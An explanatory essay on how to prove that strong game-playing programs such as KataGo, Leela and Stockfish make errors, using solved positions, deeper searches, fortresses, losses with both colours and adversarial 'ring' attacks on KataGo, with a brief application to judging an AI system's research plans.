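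In one of the original problems, only one move wins. KataGo chose three different losing moves in different searches, and even with more than 200,000 visits it put the chance of winning below 40% for every move. If it had lost a game from this position, someone reviewing the game with KataGo would probably have concluded that the position was already lost, because the defeat would have matched the program's low estimate. The solver exposed the error by identifying the winning move.

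KataGo, using its strong network and a long search, is the system in these studies most likely to have been superhuman as tested. Exact solutions show that it makes errors in these positions. But the positions are composed problems and may be much harder for KataGo than the endgames that usually arise in its games. Husna and Müller found that it often made mistakes in endgames with several long corridors of similar value, where it chose a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move. They did not compare it with human players on the same problems.

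The same kind of failure occurs in Nim, in a position that a person can solve with pencil and paper in a minute. Zhou and Riis gave an AlphaZero-style program heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 counters. The only winning move is to take seven from the heap of nine, which leaves 1, 3, 5, 5 and 2, with a nim-sum of 0. The policy network instead gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight. The value network correctly rated the resulting position as bad for the program. Although the program had all the information it needed, its search did not find the winning move, which received about 0.0002% of more than four million simulations. In chess, Leela has similarly missed a forced mate after searching more than a million nodes.

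### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery to describe how a program can win most of its games and still have such gaps. A *champion* achieves the best possible result against any opponent from the standard starting position. An *expert* finds an optimal move in every position that legal play can reach. This resembles the difference between a weak and a strong solution of a game. A champion does not have to be an expert, because it may be able to steer every game towards positions it handles well.

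They illustrate this with a game of Nim that has one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the heap of two, which leaves an even number of single counters. Each move after that removes exactly one counter, so the players' choices no longer affect the result. A program that has memorised this one opening move is therefore a champion. To be an expert, it must also find the right move when the heap of two is still there after some of the single counters have gone. That move depends on whether the number of single counters left is odd or even, a property called parity that neural networks have trouble learning.

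Zhou and Riis trained a small network for each of three games of Nim, with 5, 6 and 7 heaps, using 50 to 100 simulations per move. The heaps started with 1, 3, 5 and so on, up to 9, 11 or 13 counters. They tracked each program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions and used the nim-sum to grade the two parts of its network. The rating rose in all three games, but with seven heaps it stopped rising after about 420 rounds of training.

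Graded against exact solutions, the value network told won positions from lost ones about 90% of the time with five heaps, a little over 60% of the time with six, and hardly better than chance with seven. In the seven-heap game, the policy network's choices were almost indistinguishable from random ones. Even at the start of that game, the policy network gave nearly equal probabilities to all the moves, and the value network rated the resulting positions as about even. The seven-heap program was thus far from a champion in the strict sense, even though it had learned to beat its earlier versions. Those versions were a poor test of its play because they had similar weaknesses.

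Two further experiments support the view that parity was the main obstacle. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the neural networks for the five-heap game with lookup tables that store a separate entry for each position. The tables chose correct moves about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the policy network. In the second, they changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. Under those rules, the best strategy is to take one counter at a time, regardless of parity, and the networks learned it within ten rounds of training.

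The Nim programs were small, and larger or differently designed networks might do better. Zhou and Riis say they wanted to diagnose the difficulty, not to prove that AlphaZero's method can never master Nim. In a chess position they built to imitate a small game of Nim, Leela's policy network rated a losing move highest, but the search corrected it after only a few nodes. *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), Queen Mary University of London's announcement of the study's publication in the journal *Machine Learning*, says that the results do not diminish what self-play programs have achieved in chess and Go.

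Kong and colleagues found a similar gap between champions and experts in Chomp. Players take turns picking a square from a rectangular grid, removing it and every square below it, to its right, or both. Whoever takes the poisoned square in the top left corner loses. On square boards, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one and then mirroring the opponent's moves. No such simple strategy is known for rectangular boards in general.

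The standard AlphaZero-style program matched the solver on every winning turn in sample games on square boards, but did much worse on rectangular ones. Over 60 self-play games on a 9×10 board, it kept the win in only 487 of 800 won positions, or 61%. On a 10×11 board, it did so in 484 of 1,021, or 47%. Every one of these games began with an error. Unlike some of the mismatches in Connect Four, each failure turned a win into a loss, because Chomp has no draws and the solver doesn't rate faster wins higher.

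The researchers then trained another version of the program with the solver's answers as an additional guide. On the 10×11 board, it played 60 self-play games without an error and chose a winning move in all 793 won positions. But when they tested it on 35 won positions from games that began with random moves, it chose a winning move in only 29. The self-play games had not revealed these six errors, probably because perfect play from the start rarely or never leads to such positions.

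## Deeper search as the judge where no solution exists

Tablebases cover only chess positions with a few pieces left, so most moves fall outside them. To judge such a move, people usually run an engine on the position for longer than the player searched, and compare its choice with the move played. This engine can be the one that played the move or a different one.

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) describes the eighth game of the 2004 world championship match. Vladimir Kramnik entered it with an opening line that his engine, after a short search, had rated as winning for him. A longer search by the same kind of program showed that the mating attack of his opponent, Peter Leko, would succeed first, and Leko won the game.

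### What a larger budget adds

Stockfish uses *alpha-beta search*, which works backwards from future positions, as in the definition of game value, but stops at a chosen depth and uses an evaluation in place of the true result. It saves time by skipping lines that cannot change the final score, so it returns the same score as a full search to the same depth. Suppose the program has found that one of White's moves leaves White at least 0.3 pawns ahead. If it then finds a reply to a second move that puts White half a pawn behind, it can drop the second move without examining Black's other replies, because they could not raise that move's score.

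*Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) describes two less safe shortcuts that Stockfish uses. Forward pruning drops lines that seem too poor to be part of best play. Late move reductions assume that the engine has put its better moves first, and search the later ones to a smaller depth. A reported depth of 30 doesn't mean that Stockfish has examined every line to 30 plies, because it follows some lines further and abandons others much sooner. These restrictions disappear as the search deepens, so with unlimited time the engine would arrive at best play. In any practical amount of time, however, an ordinary deep search is not a proof, because the refutation of a move may lie in a line that the engine skipped, and most of the lines it did follow end in an estimate.

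Leela and KataGo use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which extends its tree one line at a time. At each position along the line, the program picks the move with the largest value of

Q + C · P · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average evaluation of the positions searched so far after that move, and P is the probability that the policy network assigns to the move. N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of visits to the move, and C is a factor that grows slowly. As n rises, the second term shrinks, so Q eventually outweighs P. When the search reaches its limit, the program usually plays the move with the most visits.

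Zhou and Riis show a position in which White can force mate in two moves by giving up the queen. Leela's policy network gave this sacrifice a probability of 16% and a knight move 61%. After 11 nodes the search switched to the sacrifice, and after 15 it had found the mate.

A larger budget helps both alpha-beta search and Monte Carlo tree search by letting them evaluate later positions, where threats have already played out, and sometimes reach the end of the game. Alpha-beta search passes the result of the best line straight back to the starting position, while Monte Carlo tree search averages results, so a single decisive line changes its evaluation only gradually, as more visits go down that line.

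### Centipawn loss

Analysts measure how far a move falls short of the judge's choice in centipawns. Let S(m) be the judge's score for move m, from the point of view of the player who makes it. The *centipawn loss* of m is

(the largest S over all legal moves) − S(m).

The formula is the same as the one for the size of an error under an exact solution, except that it uses the judge's estimates instead of game values. Averaging the losses over a game gives a common measure of accuracy.

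Lichess publishes a database of positions that Stockfish has analysed in its users' browsers. For one position with White to move, it lists three searches, each of which reported scores for a different number of moves:

| White's move | Search to depth 36 | Search to depth 34 | Search to depth 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop to e4 | 311 | 292 | 186 |
| Bishop to g3 | not listed | 277 | 176 |
| Pawn to h6 | not listed | not listed | 190 |

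The loss from bishop to g3 is 292 − 277 = 15 centipawns in the search to depth 34 and 190 − 176 = 14 in the search to depth 31. The pawn move is the best move at depth 31, so its loss there is zero. The search to depth 34 listed only its top two moves, so the pawn move's score was 277 or less, a loss of at least 15. An analyst who took the best score from depth 36 and the score for bishop to g3 from depth 31 would report a loss of 135 centipawns, nearly all of it due to the difference between the searches. White is well ahead after any of the three moves, and if all three win, none is an error.

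The size of a centipawn depends on the engine. According to notes from the University at Buffalo, a program can transform its evaluations in any way that preserves the order of the moves. If a programmer doubled every score that Stockfish reports, the engine would play the same moves, but every centipawn loss it assigned would double. So average losses from two engines, or from two versions of one engine, are not directly comparable.

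### A forced mate and a score of +0.4

A deeper search can return a claim that anyone can check to the end, such as "White mates in five", or an estimate, such as "White is 0.4 pawns ahead". Each line in the Lichess database has either a number of moves to a certain mate or a centipawn score, never both.

To verify a mate in five, a checker needs White's first move and a White reply to every legal defence that follows. Black moves four times before the mate, so with five legal replies each time there are at most 5⁴ = 625 lines. A patient person could play through them, and a simple program could check them immediately. An engine normally prints only one of these lines, so the checker has to work out the others.

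No such check exists for a score of +0.4. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.0 means an almost certain draw. Stockfish's *WDL* (win, draw, loss) *model* derives this scale from games the engine plays against itself, measured at move 32. So +0.4 describes how Stockfish tends to do against itself from positions with the same score, where a draw is the most likely result, but it doesn't establish the result with perfect play.

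Others read the same number differently. A forum post on Lichess, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, compares Stockfish's scale with the formula on the site's accuracy page:

Win% = 50 + 50 · (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 · centipawns)) − 1).

This gives 59% for an evaluation of +1.0. On Stockfish's scale, +1.0 means that White wins half the games and draws nearly all the rest, an expected score of about 75%.

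To prove that a move was an error, a critic has to establish the game value both before and after it. A forced mate that the player missed proves that the position was won, but the move played may also win, only more slowly. The critic must also prove that the move gave up the win, for example with a forced mate for the opponent or a tablebase entry showing that the new position is a draw.

### Evidence that depth helps

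The best evidence that more search improves an engine's moves comes from positions with an exact solution, such as the four-piece endings in which search removed nearly all of Leela's mistakes. Search also improves game results. Zahavy and colleagues estimated that AlphaZero is about 1,000 Elo points weaker when it plays its first choice of move without searching, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.003 per game against the full program.

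The evidence is less direct for ordinary positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, wanted to use Stockfish 17 as the reference for a neural network that plays chess without search. They first compared Stockfish's choices at several depths with recorded answers for 1,000 Lichess puzzles with unusual combinations of pieces, such as three white queens, and for 100 positions from ordinary games.

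| Stockfish's depth | Agreement on 1,000 puzzles | Agreement on 100 ordinary positions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.2% | 52% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 62% |
| 20 | 99.2% | 63% |
| 30 | 99.4% | 64% |

Most of the gain came before depth 15. The researchers chose depth 20 because depth 30 was only marginally better and took much longer. A puzzle has one clearly best move, but an ordinary position may have several good ones, so the low agreement on ordinary positions does not mean that Stockfish was wrong in a third of them. The recorded answers for those positions also came from an older version, Stockfish 16, which had spent a twentieth of a second on each legal move. When a deeper search improves on one of these answers, the comparison counts it as a disagreement.

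The network's score also depended on how deeply the judge searched. On the 100 ordinary positions, the network's choice matched Stockfish's 42% of the time when Stockfish searched to depth 10, 57% at depth 20, and 53% at depth 30. The four-position drop between depths 20 and 30 may be chance.

Heinz (1998) measured how often searching one ply deeper changes a chess program's choice of best move. He ran his program DarkThought to a depth of 14 plies, repeating an experiment that Hyatt and Newborn had done with the program Crafty. At depths of 11 to 14, about 16% of searches still produced a new best move. Between 30% and 50% of these moves had not been the program's first choice at any smaller depth. Neither experiment gave conclusive evidence that such changes would die out beyond 14 plies.

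These counts show that the move a 1990s program chose at depth 11 was far from final. A change was not necessarily an improvement, because the old and new moves may have had the same game value. Modern engines search much deeper and evaluate positions better, so the 16% figure may not apply to them.

### Mates that long searches missed

Gijs van Breukelen composed a chess problem in 1970 that became famous in 1987, when grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to the players at a tournament in Brussels. Only former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White wins with a knight check, followed two moves later by a sacrifice that leaves White far behind in material. The original version has a flaw that lets Black avoid mate, though White still wins.

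Maharaj and colleagues gave the problem to Stockfish 14. At depth 30, after 77 seconds, its best move was to promote a pawn to a queen, with a score of −2.84, and the winning check was not among its top five. At depth 39, after 18 minutes, it scored the check at +3.99 and the promotion at −4.88. Searching nine plies deeper raised the promotion's centipawn loss from 0 to 887.

In the corrected version, White has a forced mate about 30 plies long. An exhaustive search to depth 30 would have found it, but Stockfish did not report it until depth 37. Maharaj and colleagues attribute the delay to late move reductions, in which Stockfish searches moves near the end of its list less deeply. The sacrifice gives up material, so it was probably near the end of the list.

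Leela did not find this mate in 60 million nodes, even though the researchers estimate that it had 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish. It spent 92.5% of its search on a knight capture and 7.4%, about 4.4 million nodes, on the winning check. When the researchers played the check for it, Leela found the mate within 5.5 million nodes. At the same 7.4% share, the check would have received that many in a search of roughly 74 million nodes, which might have succeeded, but nobody would have known that from the result at 60 million alone.

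In a game against Stockfish 12, Leela searched more than a million nodes and missed a much shorter forced mate. White could force mate in five by moving a rook to c2. Zhou and Riis show that the policy network gave this move a probability of 16.5%, the second highest, and that the value network rated it almost as highly as the first choice, but the search failed to find the continuation. They say that alpha-beta search would typically find such a mate almost instantly.

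In Go, as in Leela's chess ending with queen and rook against queen, a longer search can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Husna and Müller describe an endgame problem with four winning moves. After about 1,600 visits, KataGo settled on one of them. As the search continued, its estimate for that move fell, and it switched to a losing move, which then received most of the visits. Throughout the search, KataGo gave losing moves a high chance of winning, so its averages could not separate them from the winning ones. KataGo has also lost whole games while using ten million visits per move.

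### Fortresses

A *fortress* is a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break, however large its advantage in material. Fortresses are difficult for a search because the attacker makes no progress but is still far ahead at the end of each line, so a deeper search returns the same high score. The score changes only when the fifty-move draw comes within reach, and the attacker can postpone that with a pawn move or a capture.

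*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela reached a fortress against Stockfish from a lost position. Stockfish searched 11 billion nodes and scored the position at +7 for itself. The game ended in a draw, even though Stockfish's score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, a level the paper equates with a winning chance of over 99%.

Only moving the king to g7 held the draw in that position. If Leela had played something else and lost, a review with Stockfish might have assigned the mistake little centipawn loss, because Stockfish already scored the position as lost, as in the Go endgame that KataGo misjudged. A judge that scores a drawn position as lost misses errors by the defender as well as by the attacker.

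A person can sometimes prove a fortress with very little calculation by describing a set of positions, with the attacker to move, in which the defender can answer every move with one that leads back into the set. The attacker can then never win. The mathematician Roger Penrose composed a position in which Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against four pawns. Locked pawns shut in the queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White draws by keeping the king on light squares.

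Zahavy and colleagues collected 53 positions of this kind, including variations on Penrose's, and tested whether engines could classify each as a win, a draw or a loss. Stockfish 15 was right on 42% with two minutes per position and on 57% with twenty minutes. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with code for detecting fortresses, scored 54% and 58%. The test scored evaluations rather than moves, and in some of the positions every legal move is sound. But an engine that rates a fortress as a win may enter one and turn a won game into a draw.

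Small boards provide a stricter test. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that a form of chess on a five-by-five board is a draw by giving a drawing strategy for each side. A version of Stockfish adapted to the small board scored some fully equal positions as high as +6. The adaptation may account for part of this error, since Stockfish's developers had tuned its evaluation for ordinary chess.

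*Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests why this weakness has lasted. Stockfish's developers test every change by having versions of the engine play each other, and code for detecting fortresses has not added enough strength to justify its complexity. Fortresses are rare in those games and the tests measure average results, so the developers have little reason to fix the weakness, even though they know about it.

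### A judge that shares the player's evaluation

A judge that uses the player's evaluation can only correct mistakes that further search exposes. If the evaluation is wrong in the same direction at the end of every line, the judge will agree with the player, and this will look like confirmation.

The calibration by Mészáros and colleagues is open to this objection. Lichess found its puzzles by going through 600 million analysed games and re-searching the interesting positions with Stockfish at 40 million nodes. The 99.4% agreement therefore mainly shows that one Stockfish search agrees with another. If every version of Stockfish misjudged some class of positions, the recorded solutions to those positions would also be wrong, and a player who found the right move would lose marks for it.

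Zahavy and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They chose 560 Lichess puzzles that Stockfish 15 had failed to solve with a search of 10,000 nodes. With twenty minutes per move, it solved 99.9% of them, which the researchers call perhaps not surprising, since Stockfish had verified the solutions. Given the same time, it was right on 57% of the fortress set, where people had worked out the answers by argument. The researchers had picked the fortress positions to be hard for engines, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The gap still shows that the 99.9% figure is little guide to how Stockfish would do on positions that the puzzle makers' engine could not have labelled correctly.

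If the judge shares a fraction c of the player's errors, it can detect at most a fraction 1 − c of them. The rate at which the two agree isn't enough to determine c. That requires an outside reference, such as a tablebase, a lost game or a proof that a position is a fortress.

Another experiment by Zahavy and colleagues suggests that AlphaZero's errors on fortresses come mainly from its evaluation. Increasing the search from one million to 100 million simulations raised their fully trained version's score on the fortress set from 41% to 45%. A less thoroughly trained version went from 4% to 96% after training on games that started from the puzzle positions, without the solutions. When they held back some variations of each position from training, it got 88% of those right. But the improvement carried over poorly to positions unlike those the researchers had chosen for training. When they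 held back one of Penrose's two positions and all its variations, it got only 12% right.

### A differently built judge

An engine with a different search and evaluation may fail in different positions. Monroe and Chalmers trained a neural network that evaluates positions without any search. In the fortress where Stockfish reported +7, their network put the chance of a draw at 76% and gave the saving king move a probability of 93%. In another game, Leela trapped one of Stockfish's rooks with a pawn move that their network rated best. Stockfish searched hundreds of millions of positions, but its score did not show it was worse off until several moves later, and it lost.

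The Spectator Australia published a similar game from April 2025. Stockfish rated its position as practically won, but Leela gave up its queen to set up a fortress. Stockfish still won the match. In Plaskett's problem, by contrast, Stockfish found the win and Leela did not. Sadmine and colleagues likewise found that each engine's network did better than the other's in some endings.

A judge only has to be better than the other player in the class of positions at issue, even if it is weaker overall. Monroe and Chalmers estimate that their network, playing without search, has a rating under 2,400, far below Stockfish's, yet it was right about the fortress.

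The practical problem is knowing when to believe the network. In most disagreements between a grandmaster-level network and a full Stockfish search, Stockfish is likely to be right. Monroe and Chalmers chose their examples to illustrate what the network does well, and did not count how often it is wrong when it contradicts Stockfish. A disagreement is a reason to examine a position, but settling it takes a further argument, such as a forced mate or a proof that the attacker cannot make progress.

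Engines built differently don't necessarily make independent mistakes either. On the fortress set, Stockfish 15 failed on 43% of positions at the longer time limit, and the fully trained AlphaZero failed on 55%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about 24% of positions. The actual overlap is probably larger, because some of these positions are harder than others for any engine, but the totals alone don't show how large it is.

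### More reasoning time for a research plan

Suppose an AI system proposes a year of experiments to find out why some training runs fail, and nobody on the team is better at planning such work. A critic could give the system ten times as long to review its plan. This resembles deeper search but lacks some of what makes deeper search informative in chess.

The rules of chess determine the position after every move, so an engine that looks 30 plies ahead makes no mistakes about which positions can arise. A system that looks ahead in a research plan has to predict what each experiment will show and what the team will do next. If each prediction has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row are all right is 35%. With more time, the system can consider more chains of predictions, but they come from the same model.

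Another difference is that a line in chess can end in checkmate, whereas a projected research programme ends in the system's own estimate of whether the predicted findings would be worth having. A system that overrates a whole approach would probably overrate its predicted results too, just as Stockfish scored the fortress at +7 however deep it searched.

With more time, the system can still catch oversights, such as a sample that is too small, two experiments that would answer the same question, or a computing budget that does not add up. These resemble the mistakes that Stockfish corrects between depth 10 and depth 15. To learn how often a longer review improves a verdict rather than just changing it, researchers would need plans whose merits they know in some other way. In chess, solved positions and game results provide that independent check. Without something similar, a count of how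 often the system changes its verdict has the same limitation as Heinz's figures.

Taking a majority vote over many answers has a similar weakness. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question about the plan 101 times, and the answers are independent. The majority is right about 98% of the time if each answer has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance. More samples reduce random error, but they make a systematic error look more certain.

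Samples could instead find a better plan that the first attempt missed, but someone then has to recognise it. Zahavy and colleagues met this difficulty with a team of ten AlphaZero players trained to play in different styles. On a set of about 200 hard puzzles, the team's main player solved 68% on its own, and for 84% of the puzzles at least one of the ten found the solution. When the program chose among the players' answers by its own search statistics, it solved 78%. In a separate test, differently trained players solved more puzzles than repeated searches by the main player alone. The 84% is known only because the puzzles have recorded solutions, so nobody could calculate the corresponding figure for a set of research plans.

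A second language model might provide the variety, as Leela does for Stockfish. But many language models learn from much of the same public text, including published opinions about which research is promising, so they may share more errors than two chess engines do.

A longer review is most useful when it produces an objection that people can check for themselves. If the system reports after an hour that the plan has no control group, the team can check this by reading the plan, without trusting the system's reasoning. Lowering the plan's score from eight to seven would only give the team another estimate.

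## Lost games as proof of error

A deeper search scores a move using evaluations that may contain the same mistakes as the player's. A lost game avoids this problem because the rules alone determine who lost.

### Losing from a position that was not lost

A player who makes no errors never gets a worse result than the value of the starting position. So losing from a won or drawn position proves that the player made at least one error, even if nobody knows which move it was or what the player should have done instead.

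The argument only works if we know that the position was not lost. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a Go position where this is easy to show. In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. In this position, Black has several separate groups beside a large white one, with two empty points in each gap between the black groups. If White plays in a gap, Black can take the other point and join the two groups. If White plays elsewhere, Black can close any gap. By playing this way, Black eventually joins all the groups, captures the white stones they surround and wins. When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the games, so KataGo made at least one error as Black in each of the lost games.

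### Losing with both colours

Nobody knows which player would win Go with perfect play. Black moves first, and White receives extra points in compensation, called *komi*. Wang and colleagues used a komi of 6.5, where the half point rules out draws. If a program loses as Black, that doesn't prove it made an error, because the komi may have been so high that Black was lost before the first move. But if it also loses as White with the same komi, it must have made an error in at least one of the two games, because the starting position can't be lost for both players.

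The same reasoning applies to chess and other games that allow draws:

| Value of the starting position | A loss as first player | A loss as second player |
|---|---|---|
| Win for the first player | Contains an error | May contain no error |
| Draw | Contains an error | Contains an error |
| Win for the second player | May contain no error | Contains an error |

Every row has an error in at least one column, so a program that has lost with both colours made an error in at least one of the two games, whichever row is true.

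A little algebra shows how much error the two games must contain. Let v be the value of the start for the program, r its result, a the total size of its errors and b the total size of its opponent's. The program's errors lower the value of its position and the opponent's errors raise it, so

r = v − a + b.

After a loss r is −1, which gives a = v + 1 + b. In the second game the program has the other colour, so the start is worth −v to it. Adding the two games gives

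a₁ + a₂ = (v + 1 + b₁) + (−v + 1 + b₂) = 2 + b₁ + b₂.

The unknown value v cancels out. In Go without draws, every error has size 2, so the program made at least one error in the two games. In chess, it might instead have made two smaller errors, each turning a draw into a loss. The opponent's errors add to the program's total, because each time the opponent gave away a win, the program must have made another error that returned it.

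Both games must have the same starting position, rules and komi, and the program must have the same settings. The opponents can be different, and their strength doesn't matter. Over a longer series, the number of games containing an error is at least the smaller of the program's losses as Black and its losses as White. For example, 30 losses as Black and 20 as White prove errors in at least 20 games.

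Losses with only one colour may not prove that the loser made an error. In 2026, according to press reports, Shin Jin-seo, one of the world's strongest Go players, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap. These results prove that at least one of the players made an error, but not which one. If two extra stones are enough to win with perfect play, Shin made an error in the game he lost, and KataGo may have lost the other two without making any. If they are not enough, KataGo made an error in both of its losses.

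### A defeat that depended on the scoring

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the *adversary*, to beat KataGo, using only games against a fixed copy of it. When the adversary searches ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so it learns to exploit that particular opponent.

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, and it could win with either colour. Simpler attacks almost never won as Black, although a program that played random moves along the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search.

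The first adversary took a small corner and scattered loose stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. The researchers scored the games under a version of the Tromp–Taylor rules, which a computer can apply without judgement. Under these rules, a player scores points for stones on the board and for empty areas that border only that player's stones. The loose stones therefore kept most of KataGo's territory from counting. After KataGo's last move before passing, its network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but KataGo then passed and lost by 86.

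Human players usually agree on which stones are dead, meaning they could not escape capture, and remove them before counting. Scored this way, KataGo would have won easily. Lan, Zhang and colleagues objected in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) that the adversary still loses to KataGo "based on realistic judgments". David Wu, KataGo's main developer, wrote in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* (2022) that the result was valid but did not apply to any rules humans use. Another player in the thread joked that KataGo had passed because its lead was so large, but that the player had won "because we were playing Gomoku", a game won by getting five stones in a row.

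Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had lost under rules it was trained on. Its network receives the scoring rules as input, and the researchers had switched off the options that make it pass early to suit human opponents. A critic answered in a LessWrong discussion, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional Level Go AIs*, that such positions may have been too rare in training for the network to learn the danger. A short search reveals the danger, and the adversary could no longer win once KataGo used at least 32 visits per move.

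The two sides agreed about every move and the final board, but disagreed about who had won, or at least about which way of deciding it mattered. Under the rules set before the games, KataGo lost with both colours and so made a provable error. Under the usual human rules, KataGo would have won the same games, and they would not prove that it made an error. The joke about Gomoku is a worse case, because the winner chooses the rules after the game. If a city council has not said in advance what would count as success for a new charge on drivers, its critics are in much the same position as the Gomoku player.

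### Rings of stones

The researchers next prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against the restricted KataGo for about a million games. This one wins by capturing stones, so its wins don't depend on how the players count dead stones. It also beat KataGo when KataGo was free to pass.

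The second adversary starts by placing a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside over many moves. If KataGo does not react in time, the adversary fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

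In *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu suggests that the network may have learned to judge whether a group is safe by something like walking along its stones and counting the empty points next to them. In a ring the walk never ends, so the network would count the same points repeatedly and rate the group as very safe. Large rings are rare in ordinary games, so this shortcut would almost always give the right answer, and training would have done little to correct it.

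The wins continued even when KataGo ran very long searches. The researchers estimate that this version of KataGo is stronger than the best human players when it uses more than about 128 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

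The researchers measured the adversary's win rate separately for each colour against KataGo with 8,192 visits. The totals in the table are enough to prove errors if KataGo played each colour in half the games. The adversary won 973 of the 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, so KataGo must have lost at least 473 with each colour, and it made an error in at least 473 games. At ten million visits, the adversary won 36 of 50, so KataGo lost at least 11 with each colour. It therefore made an error in at least 11 games, at a search budget that would normally make it far stronger than any human.

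The adversary is a poor Go player. On a public server it ranked at about the level of a novice, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it with both colours, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary therefore makes provable errors too. Whenever one of these errors gave KataGo a won position in a game that KataGo went on to lose, KataGo must have made a later error of its own.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert player, studied the adversary's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was the strongest available on the KGS server. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

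In one game Pelrine gave JBXKata005 nine extra stones at the start and still won. Nobody has proved that nine extra stones give a player a winning position, but Wang and colleagues say that a professional with this advantage would win virtually every game against any opponent. If they are right, this one loss is enough to show that JBXKata005 made an error, without a second game with the colours swapped.

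These wins do not depend on Tromp–Taylor scoring. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a player reports using a ring to beat a KataGo program under Japanese rules, although the program searched only 50 playouts per move.

### Versions trained to resist

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original adversary's win rate against KataGo without search had fallen from 100% to 5.9%. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and the retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

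Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two other defences. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. For each defence they trained new adversaries:

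| Program tested | Visits per move | Games won by an adversary using rings |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The researchers estimate that the transformer program reaches the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. The program produced by the nine rounds of training was also weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games against the 2022 version of KataGo.

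Win rates below 50% are weaker evidence under the two-colour argument. If an adversary wins 42% of its games, all the wins could have come with the same colour. To prove an error, a critic then needs the colours of the individual games or an analysis of the moves.

In *Beyond the Board*, a discussion of the work, KataGo's developer explains why the weakness survives retraining. Rings differ in size, in how firmly their stones connect, in the state of the group inside and in many other ways, and these features combine into an enormous number of situations. KataGo learns to handle the examples it receives, but what it learns carries over poorly to other kinds of ring, so a new adversary only has to find one kind that KataGo still misjudges.

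*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. It is better at recognising ladders, long chains of forced moves that run diagonally across the board. Tseng and colleagues report that the network also handles a set of ring positions better but is still vulnerable.

One of the new adversaries beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits without using rings. It induced KataGo to give up two stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this. According to KataGo's developer, the network's predictions for these positions do not change when the repetition rule changes, even though the rule can decide the game. Longer searches fix this mistake more easily than they fix the misjudgment of rings.

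### Finding the losing move

A lost game does not show which move was the error. In a game of 300 moves the loser made about 150, and any of them could have been the error. The two-colour argument does not show which of the two games contains the error. Starting both games from a later position leaves fewer moves to examine, but still does not identify the game or the move.

Wang and colleagues had an expert player review games that KataGo had lost and mark its last chance to win each one. In one game, KataGo could have saved its ring until the adversary's move 189, and play continued for another 109 moves. The last chance is not necessarily the only error, because KataGo may have lost a winning position earlier and regained it. A player can also make errors in a game it wins. In four of ten games that the adversary lost, it missed a chance to capture the ring.

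The researchers also tested whether more search would correct the marked mistakes. A search of 500,000 visits found a winning move in eight of ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. They then gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and in all five it still chose a move that the expert judged to be losing. The lost games show that KataGo went wrong somewhere, but because even the longest search chose these moves, the claim that they were errors rests on the expert's analysis.

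That analysis is often easy to follow. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could avoid nearly all these defeats by capturing the small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. The inner group has few empty points next to it and no way to escape. An amateur who takes over at the right moment can therefore find a better move than KataGo, even though they would lose a whole game to it.

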